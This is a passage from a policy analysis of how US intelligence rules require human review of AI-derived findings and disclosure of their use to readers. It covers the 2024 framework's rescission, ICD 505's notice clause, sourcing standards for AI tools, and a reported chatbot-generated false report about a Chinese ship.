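The US Intelligence Community's 2020 Ethics Framework makes human involvement depend on risk, since AI might do anything from basic office work to highly sensitive analysis. Staff consider at what points, "if any", a person must take part in a decision, and whether that person should be involved before analysts use the results or before the outputs are used for other purposes. They also consider what the person needs to know to judge the system's reliability, and who settles disputes about its outputs. The framework's questions on transparency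 include how staff independently verified the results.

That last question comes closest to a check on each output, but an agency could truthfully answer that nobody verified anything. The words "if any" likewise allow an agency to answer that no person is needed. The Framework does note that adding an accountable human may introduce new biases, a problem the later texts mostly neglect. For example, an analyst who already believes the plant is military will probably accept a wrong count of three cylinders more readily than a wrong count of none.

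The US Intelligence Community's companion Principles commit its agencies to "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment", especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. An assessment of a foreign plant rarely involves such an action.

The 2024 *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the Governance Framework) was stricter, but its minimum practices were binding only for AI that counted as high-impact or affected federal staff. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following them. The practices then applied until Trump rescinded them on 5 June 2026.

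Most of the practices concerned whether to approve the system. Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess the system's risks, test it in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have people outside the development team evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

Agencies also had to assess operators and train them on the particular system, including its limitations and expected ways of failing. They had to develop processes against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Finally, they had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions and actions based on AI, with clear accountability and a route to senior leaders.

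None of this obliged anyone to check each output. An agency could have met the training requirement with a short course and never found out whether its analysts caught more errors afterwards. But a separate practice required agencies to monitor regularly whether their safeguards were sufficient, which made that harder to defend. An agency probably couldn't tell whether its training against overreliance was sufficient without measuring how often staff accepted wrong answers.

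ICD 505, the directive that probably still applies, instead has separate rules for AI systems and individual findings. Each agency must have a process for approving an AI system and ensuring that it suits the intended use (D.5.c). Staff must understand the appropriate use of each AI system they work with (D.6.b(1)), and ODNI gives them a power over individual findings (D.6.b(2)).

| Kind of oversight | 2020 Ethics Framework | 2024 Governance Framework (rescinded) | ICD 505 |
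|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the system | Accuracy test before deployment; questions about what to know before approval | Risk assessment, realistic testing and, where practicable, independent evaluation, for high-impact uses | Approval process for each use (D.5.c) |
| Checking each output | Questions about when a person comes in and how staff verified results | "Appropriate" consideration or oversight of decisions, for high-impact uses | Staff must be able to review; no express duty to do so |
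| Approving the final product | No specific question | Senior approval for some risky uses, but not for each product | No rule of its own |
| Overruling the machine | Question about who resolves disputes | No express power; staff could report unsafe or anomalous uses | Staff must be able to reject or replace findings (D.6.b(2)) |

The gap in the table's row on final products is smaller than it looks, because agencies were already reviewing their assessments before they used AI, and ODNI's sourcing directive assumes that review. But someone doing an ordinary review of a draft may never look at the photograph.

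### Whether ordinary analysis was high-impact

The Biden administration's 2024 Governance Framework defined AI as high-impact if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, privacy, safety or several other interests. The framework also listed activities for which AI was presumed to be high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. One was the use of AI as "a sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis".

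An ordinary assessment that uses some AI does not fit that entry. If the cylinder count appears beside ten reports from human sources, AI is not the sole means of producing the paper. The drafters could have listed AI that significantly influences finished analysis, and their choice of a much narrower phrase suggests that they meant to exclude most AI-assisted work.

The entry joins "producing" to "disseminating", so on a literal reading it might not cover even a report written entirely by AI. A model could write a whole report on the plant, and an officer could send it out without reading it. AI would then be the sole means of producing the report but arguably not of disseminating it. An agency that took the entry's purpose seriously would not use this loophole, but the wording leaves it open.

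The general definition could still have covered an ordinary assessment, because the list was not exhaustive and agencies had to review every existing or planned use against the definition. But whether a finding is a principal basis for a decision depends on what the reader does with it. The model's cylinder count would be a minor detail if the president filed the paper on the plant, but a principal basis for an act with grave risks if he ordered a strike mainly because of the count. The agency had to classify the model before anyone could know which would happen.

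A ranking model is an even harder case. A president who holds back because an assessment states that "no reporting indicates work on a warhead" may be relying chiefly on the order in which a machine sorted 4,000 documents. This use would seem to meet the definition of high-impact, but few officials would think of a search tool that way.

Assessments that name individuals were more likely to qualify. The list included classifying a person as a suspected terrorist or other national security threat to inform decisions about that person's liberty, job or immigration status. Department heads also had to add their own categories where needed, so an agency could have voluntarily brought AI-assisted analysis under the practices.

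Most ordinary finished analysis therefore probably fell outside the category. For uses outside it, the Framework only encouraged agencies to follow the practices as far as was practicable and appropriate. The repeal in June removed fewer binding checks from ordinary assessments than the length of the 2024 list might suggest.

### The power to reject a machine's finding

Clause D.6.b(2) of ICD 505 has no such threshold. Agencies must ensure that their staff can "review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's findings or recommendations "when appropriate". This requirement covers the cylinder count, a summary of sixty reports and an AI-generated suggestion that the plant is military, however small a part each plays in the assessment.

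D.6.b(2) requires the agency to give its staff a real opportunity to disagree. An agency would breach the clause if it bought a drafting tool that inserted findings nobody could edit. But the clause does not require analysts to review the findings. An analyst could accept every finding for a year without opening a source document, and her agency would still comply as long as she could have objected.

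ODNI did not explain "when appropriate". The phrase may describe when an analyst should use her power to reject findings, or it may let the agency decide which findings she can reject. The first reading is more sensible, since nobody can say in advance which findings will turn out wrong. Under either reading, she doesn't have to record that she read and accepted a finding, so a later reader of the file can't tell an accepted finding from an unread one.

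The clause also leaves open what makes an analyst "able" to challenge a finding. An analyst who knows no Russian can delete a translated sentence about "enrichment", but she cannot tell that the original word, *obogashchenie*, might refer to copper ore. She also has little basis for challenging a clustering model's grouping of forty trading companies if she cannot inspect the correlations behind it. Time is another limit, since an hour to review 200 findings leaves her 18 seconds for each. A demanding reading of the clause would require an agency to provide the expertise, source documents and time to check findings, while a minimal reading would require only that analysts can delete them.

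The power belongs to intelligence personnel, including an analyst at another agency who sees the draft during coordination, but not to the policymaker who reads the finished paper. If an ambassador questioned an AI system directly before a meeting, only she would see the answer, and D.6.b(2) would give her no rights.

Other rules may still create a duty to check. Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and the analytic standards call for accuracy, so a careful analyst has good reason to open the photograph. She has to work out for herself how much she must check, including whether a sample would be enough.

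### The CIA report made without human involvement

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said at a Special Competitive Studies Project event that the agency had for the first time used AI to generate an intelligence report, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor described the report more strongly, as written without human involvement, and The Decoder, citing Politico, called it "fully autonomous".

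These versions differ in meaning. The CIA would still have used AI to generate a report if an officer had chosen the question, selected the files and rewritten half the text. "Without human involvement" excludes at least the rewriting, but probably not all human involvement, since someone presumably decided to run the system and gave it access to secret files.

The press accounts do not identify the report's subject, the model or the material it drew on. They also leave open whether the report went to anyone outside the CIA, whether an officer read it first and who approved its release. It may not have been finished analysis, because "intelligence report" can also mean a write-up of what a single agent said. The date is also unclear, because Defense One calls the event recent but lists it among the agency's achievements of the previous year.

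One possibility is that the phrase described only the drafting. The CIA might have approved the system beforehand, and an officer might have checked the text against its sources and signed it off. In that case, a machine would have written the report but a person would have reviewed it thoroughly, and the headlines would have misled readers about the human review, which is the part that matters.

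If the phrase was literally true up to the moment of release, nobody checked the output and nobody approved the product. This might not have breached D.6.b(2), as long as CIA staff could have rejected the findings. Until June 2026 the Governance Framework would have been the stronger constraint. It presumed that AI-only finished analysis was high-impact and prohibited agencies from releasing it without a warning to the reader. With the Framework gone, no public American rule expressly requires a person to read an AI-only report before an agency releases it.

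Under ODNI's definition, the sourcing rules in ICD 206 cover only products that the agency has reviewed or validated. Read literally, the definition exempts a report that went out with no review at all. ODNI had no reason to consider a report that no one had read, and it can hardly have intended this result. A lawyer would probably answer that an agency may not avoid a rule by skipping a step the rule assumes.

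Ellis's plans for the next few years involve people more. He said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) adds that humans would still be "looped into the process", which could describe any of the four kinds of oversight. A key judgment is the assessment's answer to the question, so drafting one is closer to thinking than Ellis allowed.

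Using software to compare drafts with the standards would automate part of the review. It could be a useful extra check, because fatigue does not affect a program's search for missing endnotes. But if the same model drafts a judgment and then approves its sourcing, it may well make the same mistake twice, and a clean result gives a manager another reason not to check the sourcing.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

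A near miss in the spring of 2026 suggests how this can go wrong. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began to plan a response.

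Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the rest of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which one source called "entirely false", and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had made it.

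The power to overrule the machine worked in this case, but it was the report's readers who used it, just in time. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information about the procedures applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation, so it is unknown whether anyone had checked the output by then. How the system was approved is also unclear, since CNN's sources did not know whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official doubted that the difference mattered much, and is quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* as calling the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

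The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Military readers treat the standard format as a sign that a report is reliable, because analysts used to have to do some work to produce a report in that format. A chatbot can supply the format in seconds. The officers who saw the report may reasonably have assumed that someone had already checked the cargo.

All of this rests on CNN's anonymous sources, and the other outlets repeat CNN without adding evidence. The Pentagon did not comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so it is impossible to judge how easily an attentive reviewer would have spotted the mistake. The role of the underlying intelligence is also unclear, because a vague manifest might have misled an analyst working without AI too.

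It is also unclear which rules applied. ICD 505 covers the intelligence agencies and other bodies designated as part of the intelligence community, and an analyst at a military command may have been outside it. The 2024 Governance Framework covered the defence department and was probably still in force. A boarding that risked a clash with China was an action with significant risks to national security, and the chatbot's answer was apparently a principal basis for it. But the department would have needed to foresee such a use when it decided what its analysts could ask a chatbot. According to Hindustan Times, intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders, with no common standard for verifying their output.

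### How often reviewers catch errors

One known near miss is not enough to calculate an error rate. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel had used the department's GenAI.mil platform, entering tens of millions of prompts within five months. The record would be remarkably good if the ship were the only serious mistake in all that use, but officials found that mistake because they were about to act on it. A false sentence in a paper that nobody acts on may never be noticed.

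Experiments can measure the tendency more directly, because the experimenter knows the right answer. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting, with help from a decision aid. The researchers varied whether the aid was a human or an AI and how competent they said it was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and general trust in AI also affected the results.

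American rules rely on training, but a short introductory course could, in principle, move staff from mild distrust to overreliance and leave them worse at catching errors than before. The study does not prove that it would, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge and probably in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public doing an isolated task. Professional analysts have training in weighing evidence and a reputation to protect, but they may also see the same tool give correct answers hundreds of times before a wrong one.

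Better systems can make reviewers less watchful because they produce long runs of correct answers. In a hypothetical case, a model produces 200 findings a week, of which 3 percent are wrong, and an analyst catches 80 percent of the errors. She misses an average of 1.2 of the six errors each week. A new version is wrong only 0.5 percent of the time, or about once a week. If she now trusts it enough to catch only 20 percent of its errors, she misses an average of 0.8 a week. The model makes one-sixth as many errors, but the number that reach finished assessments falls by only a third. An agency that tested only the model would miss this effect.

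An agency could measure the catch rate by planting errors. Suppose it puts 20 false findings among the real ones and the analyst catches 12, or 60 percent. If she also caught nine real errors in the same period, there were probably about 15 in all, and she missed about six. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. It is also valid only if real errors are about as hard to spot as planted ones. The agency must also remove every planted error before release. Even so, a manager would learn more from a rough figure than from a certificate showing that the analyst had completed a course.

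Final approval can also fail, with or without AI. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 products retracted or substantially revised because they did not meet tradecraft standards and were not independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified the products after reviewing hundreds of finished reports from the past decade, and an internal review led by Ellis reached the same conclusion.

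The announcement does not mention AI, and the reports presumably went through normal approval when they first appeared. It is not a reliable basis for a failure rate, partly because the board and the director both serve a president with an interest in which old assessments look biased. Either managers approved 19 papers that they should have sent back, or the later review was wrong. In both cases, experienced officials disagreed about whether finished papers met the standards, and those papers had human authors whom a reviewer could question.

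### How much to delegate

Some people in the intelligence profession think the greater danger is delegating too little. Martin's account of intelligence work as delegation, in *AI and Expertise*, helps their case. A president doesn't check the translation of an intercept, and nobody thinks this irresponsible, because he relies on an institution with a record of getting translations right.

One could argue from there that an analyst should treat a well-tested system in the same way. Checking everything takes time and can make the result worse. Overruling the machine improves an assessment only if the analyst is right more often than the machine when they disagree. If they disagree on 100 cylinder counts, and the machine is right on 60 and she is right on 40, always using her own figure produces 20 more errors than always using the machine's. She would do better to accept the machine's counts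 and spend the time assessing the cylinders' significance.

Delay also carries risks. William Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst at the CIA, warns that without change the intelligence agencies may become obsolete before they realize it. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he attributes the pressure for radical change to the pace of generative AI and the need to meet customers' demands. Policymakers who can't get an official answer in time may well ask a commercial chatbot instead, and no analyst will review its answer.

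The CIA's leadership has already sped up the approval of new systems. Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, said that acquiring a new technology across the agency used to take up to 24 months, followed by at least nine more for a security assessment. The agency now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months and made nearly 400 in half a year. He added that only people can decide which path to follow, but that commitment concerns large choices and leaves open whether a person has to look at the cylinders. If an agency examines systems more quickly before adopting them, it will leave more of their faults for analysts to find in the outputs.

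Debora Pfaff, a research professor at the Ann Caracristi Institute, takes the opposite view. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), she argues that sensemaking is central to an analyst's work. It includes forming hypotheses, judging between interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. She holds that AI cannot think, and remarks that a language model, if asked, will answer that it can generate patterns but no new knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of itself reflects what its developers trained it to write. Her account of analysts' work is more persuasive. Analysts find out how strong a judgment is partly by arguing with colleagues who interpret the same reports differently, and a fluent AI-generated draft that arrives before anyone has formed a view may prevent that argument.

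Time pressure makes this worse. When software can produce proposed findings in seconds, a manager who wants a faster product has little left to shorten except the review, and the easiest way to shorten that is to sign without reading. This can happen without anyone deciding to abandon human review. An analyst might approve one summary without opening the reports because a minister is waiting, see nothing go wrong, and do the same the next day, while the forms on file still show that a person approved each paper.

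Better records might make human review more effective. The Cipher Brief argues that AI tools can log each step of an analyst's work, including the hypotheses she considered and the biases she weighed, and that readers could then search and audit the analysis itself. A reviewer could use such a log to see which source documents the analyst opened and to concentrate on findings that nobody had examined. But someone has to read the log, and a tired reviewer can approve it as hastily as a draft. The log would also be less useful if a model wrote the entries to explain a conclusion it had already reached.

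The argument for delegation is strongest where an agency can find out later whether the machine was right. Linguists can retranslate a sample of intercepts, and imagery analysts can recount cylinders, so the agency can raise or lower its trust in a system for those jobs. But an agency may wait years to learn whether a foreign government intended the plant for weapons, or never learn, so a system that judges intentions cannot build up a record that would justify leaving its answers unchecked. An analyst with limited time should therefore check every machine finding on which a judgment about intentions depends, and check only samples of routine translation and counting.

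## Disclosure: what the reader must be told

An analyst can recount the cylinders in a photograph, but a policymaker who reads "three cylinders stood at the loading dock" can tell how far to trust the figure only if the assessment explains where it came from. The assessment could include just a general line such as "AI contributed to this assessment". It could go further and state that an object-detection model counted the cylinders and an imagery analyst agreed with the count. It could also indicate how far to trust the result, for example by adding that the model found about four in five of the cylinders in test photographs.

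A disclosure that says only that AI contributed is of little use to readers. Those who can question the analyst can ask which parts came from AI, but the rest must either discount the whole paper or ignore the disclosure. If the disclosure also explains how AI was used, readers can tell which sentence to ask about. They still need evidence of the method's reliability to decide how much to trust that sentence.

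American rules deal mostly with the fact that AI was used. The 2020 Ethics Framework includes a question about how staff verified the results, which is closer to what a policymaker needs to know. But the question is for the staff who run the system, and they can answer it without telling the policymaker anything.

### The 2024 warning for AI-only reports

The firmest American rule on disclosure was in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. It prohibited agencies from using AI to "produce and disseminate reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs" without "sufficient warnings" for readers to recognize that AI outputs were the only basis.

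The framework prohibited AI-only reports unless they carried a warning that let the reader recognise their origin, so a mark only in a file's metadata would probably not have been enough. Chief AI officers could waive the framework's risk practices for up to a year at a time, but not its prohibitions. This prohibition also had no exception for secrecy, so an agency that could not admit to using AI had to keep an AI-only report to itself or find other evidence for it. The warning could be very brief, however, because it did not have to name the model, describe any checks or give an error rate.

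The word "solely" exempted most AI-assisted analysis from the warning requirement. An analyst who had one agent's report alongside the model's cylinder count would not have had to warn readers, even if the report was trivial and her conclusion depended on the count. If the count was her only evidence, writing every word herself would not have exempted her.

The rule was less clear when a model drafted a paper from ten agents' reports. Every sentence would be an AI output, but the evidence would come from people, and the framework did not specify whether such a paper was "based" on the AI output or on the human evidence. Requiring a warning fits the rule's purpose better, because a reader who sees no warning will assume that an analyst read the reports.

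The false report about the Chinese ship shows how much the wording left open to dispute. According to CNN, officials learned only late that a chatbot had been involved, so they are very unlikely to have received an adequate warning. If the framework was still in force and the claim about the cargo rested only on the chatbot's answer, the report probably fell under the prohibition. But the analyst had started with real intelligence about the manifest and could have argued that the report rested on that too. The prohibitions also applied only to uses "with the intent or purpose" of doing what they listed, so an analyst who forgot to include the warning would have had another defence.

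The same framework entitled federal employees to more disclosure. As far as other law and policy allowed, agencies had to notify an employee when AI helped inform an adverse decision about her, such as one on her access to classified information, even if AI's contribution was partial. A president deciding on a strike was entitled to know about AI's role only if AI had supplied the report's whole basis.

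For the intelligence agencies, the rescission removed a narrow rule that had no exceptions, but ICD 505 still requires much of the same disclosure. The loss is greater outside those agencies, because the framework also bound the departments of defence, state, energy, treasury and others. We found no public rule that now requires a military command outside the intelligence community to warn readers about an AI-only report. Agencies also no longer have to provide the training the framework prescribed for "consumers of AI outputs", which might have helped readers understand a warning.

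### Notice under ICD 505

In clause D.6.b of ICD 505, ODNI requires agencies to notify recipients, "such as through a watermark", when intelligence community AI "produced or substantially influenced" the "IC data" they receive. Agencies are exempt if operational considerations, security or the protection of sources and methods "prevent notification". The clause covers much more than the 2024 warning because it applies even when AI is not the only basis for the material, but almost every phrase in it is open to interpretation.

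A finished assessment may not count as "IC data". ODNI already had a precise term for assessments, "disseminated analytic product", but did not use it here. The preceding clause, on who is responsible for conclusions, uses the word "analysis", which suggests that "data" might mean only intercepts, images and tables.

The wider reading is still more convincing. ODNI's *ICD 504*, the directive on data management, defines data as recorded information in any form, including information that an agency creates. That definition applies only to ICD 504, which FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list, dates to June 2024. But ODNI refers to ICD 504 in the AI directive and calls what a model produces "AI output data" there. The narrow reading would also be odd, because an analyst would learn that a machine had counted the cylinders but the president, who has less chance to check, would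 not. A written assessment therefore probably counts as IC data, but a spoken briefing may not, because nobody has recorded it.

D.6.b also applies only if the AI belongs to the American intelligence community. If Britain sent Washington a report in which a British model had counted the cylinders, D.6.b would not clearly require an American agency to mention the model, even if the agency knew about it. A contractor's model counts if the contractor used it on the agency's behalf, but it is less clear whether D.6.b applies when an agency buys a finished commercial report that a vendor's AI helped to write.

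ODNI did not define "substantially influenced". A better test than the amount of text is whether any claim that matters to the paper's conclusions would be missing or different without the AI. Measuring text would require a notice for an assistant that corrected the grammar on every page but not for a model that supplied the one decisive fact. If the test is the effect on claims, the cylinder count is a substantial influence when the judgment about the plant depends on it. So is a drafting assistant's change from "likely" to "very likely", although it adds only one word. A ranking model substantially influences the claim that "no reporting indicates work on a warhead".

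This test is hard to apply because an analyst often can't know what she would have written without the AI. She could record her provisional view before opening the AI's summary and compare the two afterwards, but the directive doesn't require this. The chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies may issue standards and guidance to implement the directive, and could use that power to define the phrase.

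The exception applies where secrecy or operations "prevent" notification, not where they only complicate it. Stating that AI contributed to an assessment will rarely expose a source, but naming the model or the files it searched might. In most cases an agency could leave out those details and keep the notice. Sometimes, though, the fact that AI was used is itself sensitive. If a foreign government did not know that American software could read a certain official's handwriting, a label on the transcript could reveal the capability. ODNI recognises the general problem elsewhere in the directive, requiring agencies to house AI on systems approved for the capabilities that the AI reveals.

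D.6.b doesn't specify who must give the notice or who decides that the exception applies, and none of the 21 duties that ODNI lists for agency heads mentions telling recipients. The clause doesn't require senior approval, a written reason or any sign to the reader that the agency has withheld something. A policymaker therefore cannot distinguish a paper written without AI from one whose label an agency removed for security reasons.

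A watermark reading "AI" would satisfy the clause even where it applies in full. The only provision that covers explaining the machine's role is the reference to "methodologies" in ODNI's *ICD 203*, and that reference is a recommendation, not a requirement.

### Citing an AI tool as a source

ODNI's most detailed public rules on describing AI are in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which it signed on 2 December 2024. The standard is for open-source intelligence, which is drawn entirely from public or commercial information. Bob Wilkinson, a retired army intelligence officer who trains open-source specialists, told Federal News Network that it also applies to all-source analysis. The outlet reported that the standard covers classification models and generative AI, and replaces a 2017 version that was not public. That version did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research's *Sourcing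 for OSINT*.

Under the new standard, an analyst cites an AI tool much as she would cite a human source. Pangea Research compares a model's training data to an agent's access, its accuracy rate to the agent's reliability, and its known ways of failing to the agent's limitations. The comparison is helpful but fails in one important respect. A language model that summarises news about a plant has no access of its own, unlike an agent who has seen something inside. The analyst therefore needs to cite the news reports too, since they are the evidence. The standard partly addresses this by saying that when a provider is not the original source of the data, the citation should include who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and what changes the provider made.

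*ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's guide by Ervin Zubic, says an analyst must record an AI tool's name, version, relevant settings and performance, and the origin of its training data. Performance can include precision and recall. Suppose a test set of photographs contains 200 cylinders, and the model marks 180 objects as cylinders, 162 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its marks that are correct, is 162 out of 180, or 90 percent. Its recall, the share of the cylinders that it finds, is 162 out of 200, or 81 percent.

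These details supplement the ordinary parts of an endnote. ICD 206, ODNI's general sourcing directive, requires a classification marking, the originator, an identifier that lets a reader find the source, and normally a title. Mason writes in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a post for the software vendor Babel Street, that the open-source standard also requires a source descriptor, a short narrative on what affects the source's quality or credibility.

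The sample below combines these elements for a commercial satellite photograph. The names and figures are invented, and the layout is not ODNI's template.

> (U) Example Imaging Company; image EX-0504-117; "Industrial site, loading dock"; 4 May 2026; company archive, accessed 6 May 2026. AI tool: SampleDetect, version 3.2, detection threshold 0.80. Training data: commercial satellite images of industrial sites, 2018–2025, labelled by the company. Company test results: precision 90 percent, recall 81 percent. Source descriptor: The model identified three uranium hexafluoride cylinders. An imagery analyst examined the photograph and agreed. The company's tests included few nuclear sites, so the model may confuse these cylinders with other tanks.

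The "(U)" marks the entry as unclassified. The last sentence of the descriptor is probably the most useful part for a policymaker, who learns from it that the 90 percent may not hold for this plant.

Generated text is harder to cite. The standard's example of a descriptor for generative AI, as Mason reproduces it, names the platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader can see how the analyst obtained the text, but not whether it is accurate or whether anyone looked up the citations, which a model can invent. This omission is strange because the descriptor is supposed to address quality.

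Rerunning a prompt is also an unreliable way to recover the source, because the same model can give a different answer the next day, so the analyst has to save the answer itself. Pangea Research reports that the standard requires agencies to keep, for at least a year after a product appears, a record of any rapidly changing source that helped shape its conclusions. Zubic adds that the period is longer for long-term products such as National Intelligence Estimates. Agencies should surely keep chatbot answers for the same periods, whether or not they strictly count as rapidly changing sources.

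The amount of sourcing required also depends on the kind of product. Pangea Research says that a full open-source assessment needs citations with quality descriptions, a curated daily summary needs only to identify its sources, and internal research databases need no formal citations. An AI-derived entry could therefore go into a database without a citation, and another analyst could later use it in an assessment without knowing its origin.

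The standard leaves a larger gap because it governs only public and commercial information. It probably does not apply when the same model counts cylinders in a photograph from a secret American satellite, so only the general endnote rules and the bare notice under ICD 505 would cover that count. Readers may therefore be told less about the AI behind a secret finding than about the AI behind an open-source one, even though they have far less chance of checking the secret finding themselves.

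### A machine-translated intercept

The NSA's software translates *obogashchenie* in the intercepted call as "enrichment". Because intelligence community AI produced all of the English text, the analyst who receives it must be told, unless the exception applies. If she quotes the translation as evidence that the plant enriches uranium, the AI has also substantially influenced her assessment, and her readers should receive the notice too.

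The reader needs to know that one important word has two meanings and that no linguist has checked it. A watermark on the assessment would be correct but nearly useless, because it would convey neither fact. The analyst can state both in the source descriptor under ICD 206 or, better, in the sentence itself, though no specific rule on AI requires her to.

If the phrase instead comes from a Russian newspaper and she uses a free public translation site, ICD 505's notice clause does not apply to the site. But the open-source standard covers the newspaper because it is public information, so she should probably cite the tool. Oddly, the newspaper translation would then come with a fuller explanation than the secret intercept.

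### A summary rewritten by an analyst

Suppose a model summarises sixty reports on the plant, and the analyst rewrites the summary until none of the model's phrases remain. A watermark on the summary does not carry over to her paragraph. Only she knows that the paragraph began with a model, so readers will see the notice only if she passes it on.

If an analyst rewrites an AI summary of sixty reports in her own words, her paragraph still reflects the model's selection of which reports to mention. If she opened none of the reports, AI substantially influenced the paragraph in any ordinary sense of the phrase, and under the 2024 framework a paper built only on that summary might have counted as AI-only. She has a good case for giving no notice if she read all sixty and used the summary only to check her notes. Most real cases will fall between these two, with the analyst opening perhaps a dozen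 reports and relying on the summary for the rest.

Her endnotes can mislead the reader further if they cite all sixty reports, because the reader will assume that she read them. Accurate notes would cite the dozen she opened, and cite the machine's summary for anything from the other 48. She could also say in her source descriptions that she saw most of the reports only through a model.

### A judgment that passes through two agencies

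In the last case, an imagery agency issues a report on the three cylinders and labels the count as AI-derived. A CIA analyst uses the count in an assessment, along with ten reports from human sources. The staff of the President's Daily Brief then reduce her assessment to three sentences.

The imagery agency has met its duty to the CIA analyst by labelling its report. She must now decide whether the model substantially influenced her own paper, and she might reasonably decide that it did not, since the count is only one of eleven pieces of evidence. Her endnote still leads to the labelled report. But the briefing staff may keep the cylinder count and cut the reports from human sources, because a count is short and easy to picture. If they do, the main evidence the president sees will be an AI-derived finding whose label is two documents away.

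Nobody in this chain has clearly broken a rule. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) says sourcing should let readers find and retrieve the sources, but that analysts should avoid exhaustive lists so that others can decide quickly whether to reuse the material. That works for a CIA analyst with time and access, but a president will not follow an endnote to another agency's database. Agencies also produce less classified versions of their reports for wider circulation, and an editor who removes sensitive detail may remove the AI notice with it.

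If each of the two handovers preserves a notice nine times in ten, about one notice in five will be lost before it reaches the president. ODNI requires agencies to maintain traceability between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". This should help an investigator reconstruct the chain later, but it does not ensure that the president sees the notice at the briefing.

The simplest remedy is to put the disclosure in the same sentence as the finding, as in "A detection model counted three cylinders, and an imagery analyst agreed." The disclosure can then survive copying, and an editor who shortens the sentence has to deliberately remove the mention of the model. The briefing staff should also ask again whether AI substantially influenced the shortened text, since a paper with less evidence depends more on the evidence that remains.

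### Whether labels help

Once every analyst has an AI assistant, nearly every assessment will qualify for an AI label, and policymakers may start to ignore the labels. Suppose 90 of every 100 papers carry a label and two of those 90 contain a serious machine error. A policymaker who queries every labelled paper will make 45 queries for each error he finds, and he will soon give up. If agencies labelled only papers in which an important judgment depends on an unchecked AI-derived finding, there might be ten labelled papers, including the same two with errors, and he would make five queries for each error. But someone has to decide which papers to label, and a flawed paper that is wrongly left unlabelled will look safe to readers.

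Labels can also discredit sound work. A minister who distrusts AI may dismiss the cylinder count because of one word at the top of the page, even if an imagery analyst has carefully confirmed it. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment on automation bias suggests that readers could react in opposite ways, depending on how much they know about AI. The new official vocabulary adds to the problem, because a label attributing a finding to "Super Intelligence" may sound to some readers like a recommendation.

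Analysts will notice these reactions. If readers respond less favourably to labelled papers, an analyst has a reason to decide that the AI's influence on her own paper was not quite substantial, and D.6.b leaves her wide discretion to do so.

These are good objections to a label that says only "AI-assisted", but they are much weaker against an explanation of how the AI contributed. The minister who dismisses the label has less reason to dismiss a count that a named model made and a trained analyst confirmed. And if the agency says nothing and he later learns that a machine supplied a finding he relied on, he may stop trusting its other papers, including those written without AI.

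Air University's *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* proposes that the service's official documents include a prominent statement disclosing the use of generative AI and certifying the accuracy of the generated material, along with a citation for each generated passage. The citations are the most promising part because they show readers which passages to check. The certification is riskier because, if the wording is standard, analysts may leave it in without checking anything, and readers will be more confident than they should be.

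Intelligence agencies would also have to keep such notices short. British advice is to present technical information in layers, so an assessment could describe the AI's role in the sentence that states the judgment and put test results in an endnote. Policymakers would see the part they need, and their staff could look up the rest.

An agency could test which form of notice works best by giving three groups of readers the same assessment with no notice, a bare label or a one-sentence explanation. An analyst would have confirmed the cylinder count for half of each group, and nobody would have checked it for the other half. A useful notice should lead readers to trust the confirmed count more, which a bare label cannot do because it is the same in both cases. The trial would need to run for several months, because readers who study the notice in their first assessment may have stopped reading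 it by their two-hundredth.

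## Stating how uncertain a machine-derived finding is

A policymaker who learns that a detection model counted the cylinders still needs to know how likely the count is to be wrong. The model attaches a number, say 0.9, to each object it marks, and a hurried analyst may be tempted to copy that number into the assessment or pick the word that matches it. ODNI's analytic standards prescribe terms for likelihood, so a bare "0.9" would not satisfy them, but no known public American rule covers how to convert the number into one of those terms.

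Britain has general standards on uncertainty for its assessment staff. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied how to express uncertainty when AI is involved, but their research and advice are not binding.

### The British yardstick and standards

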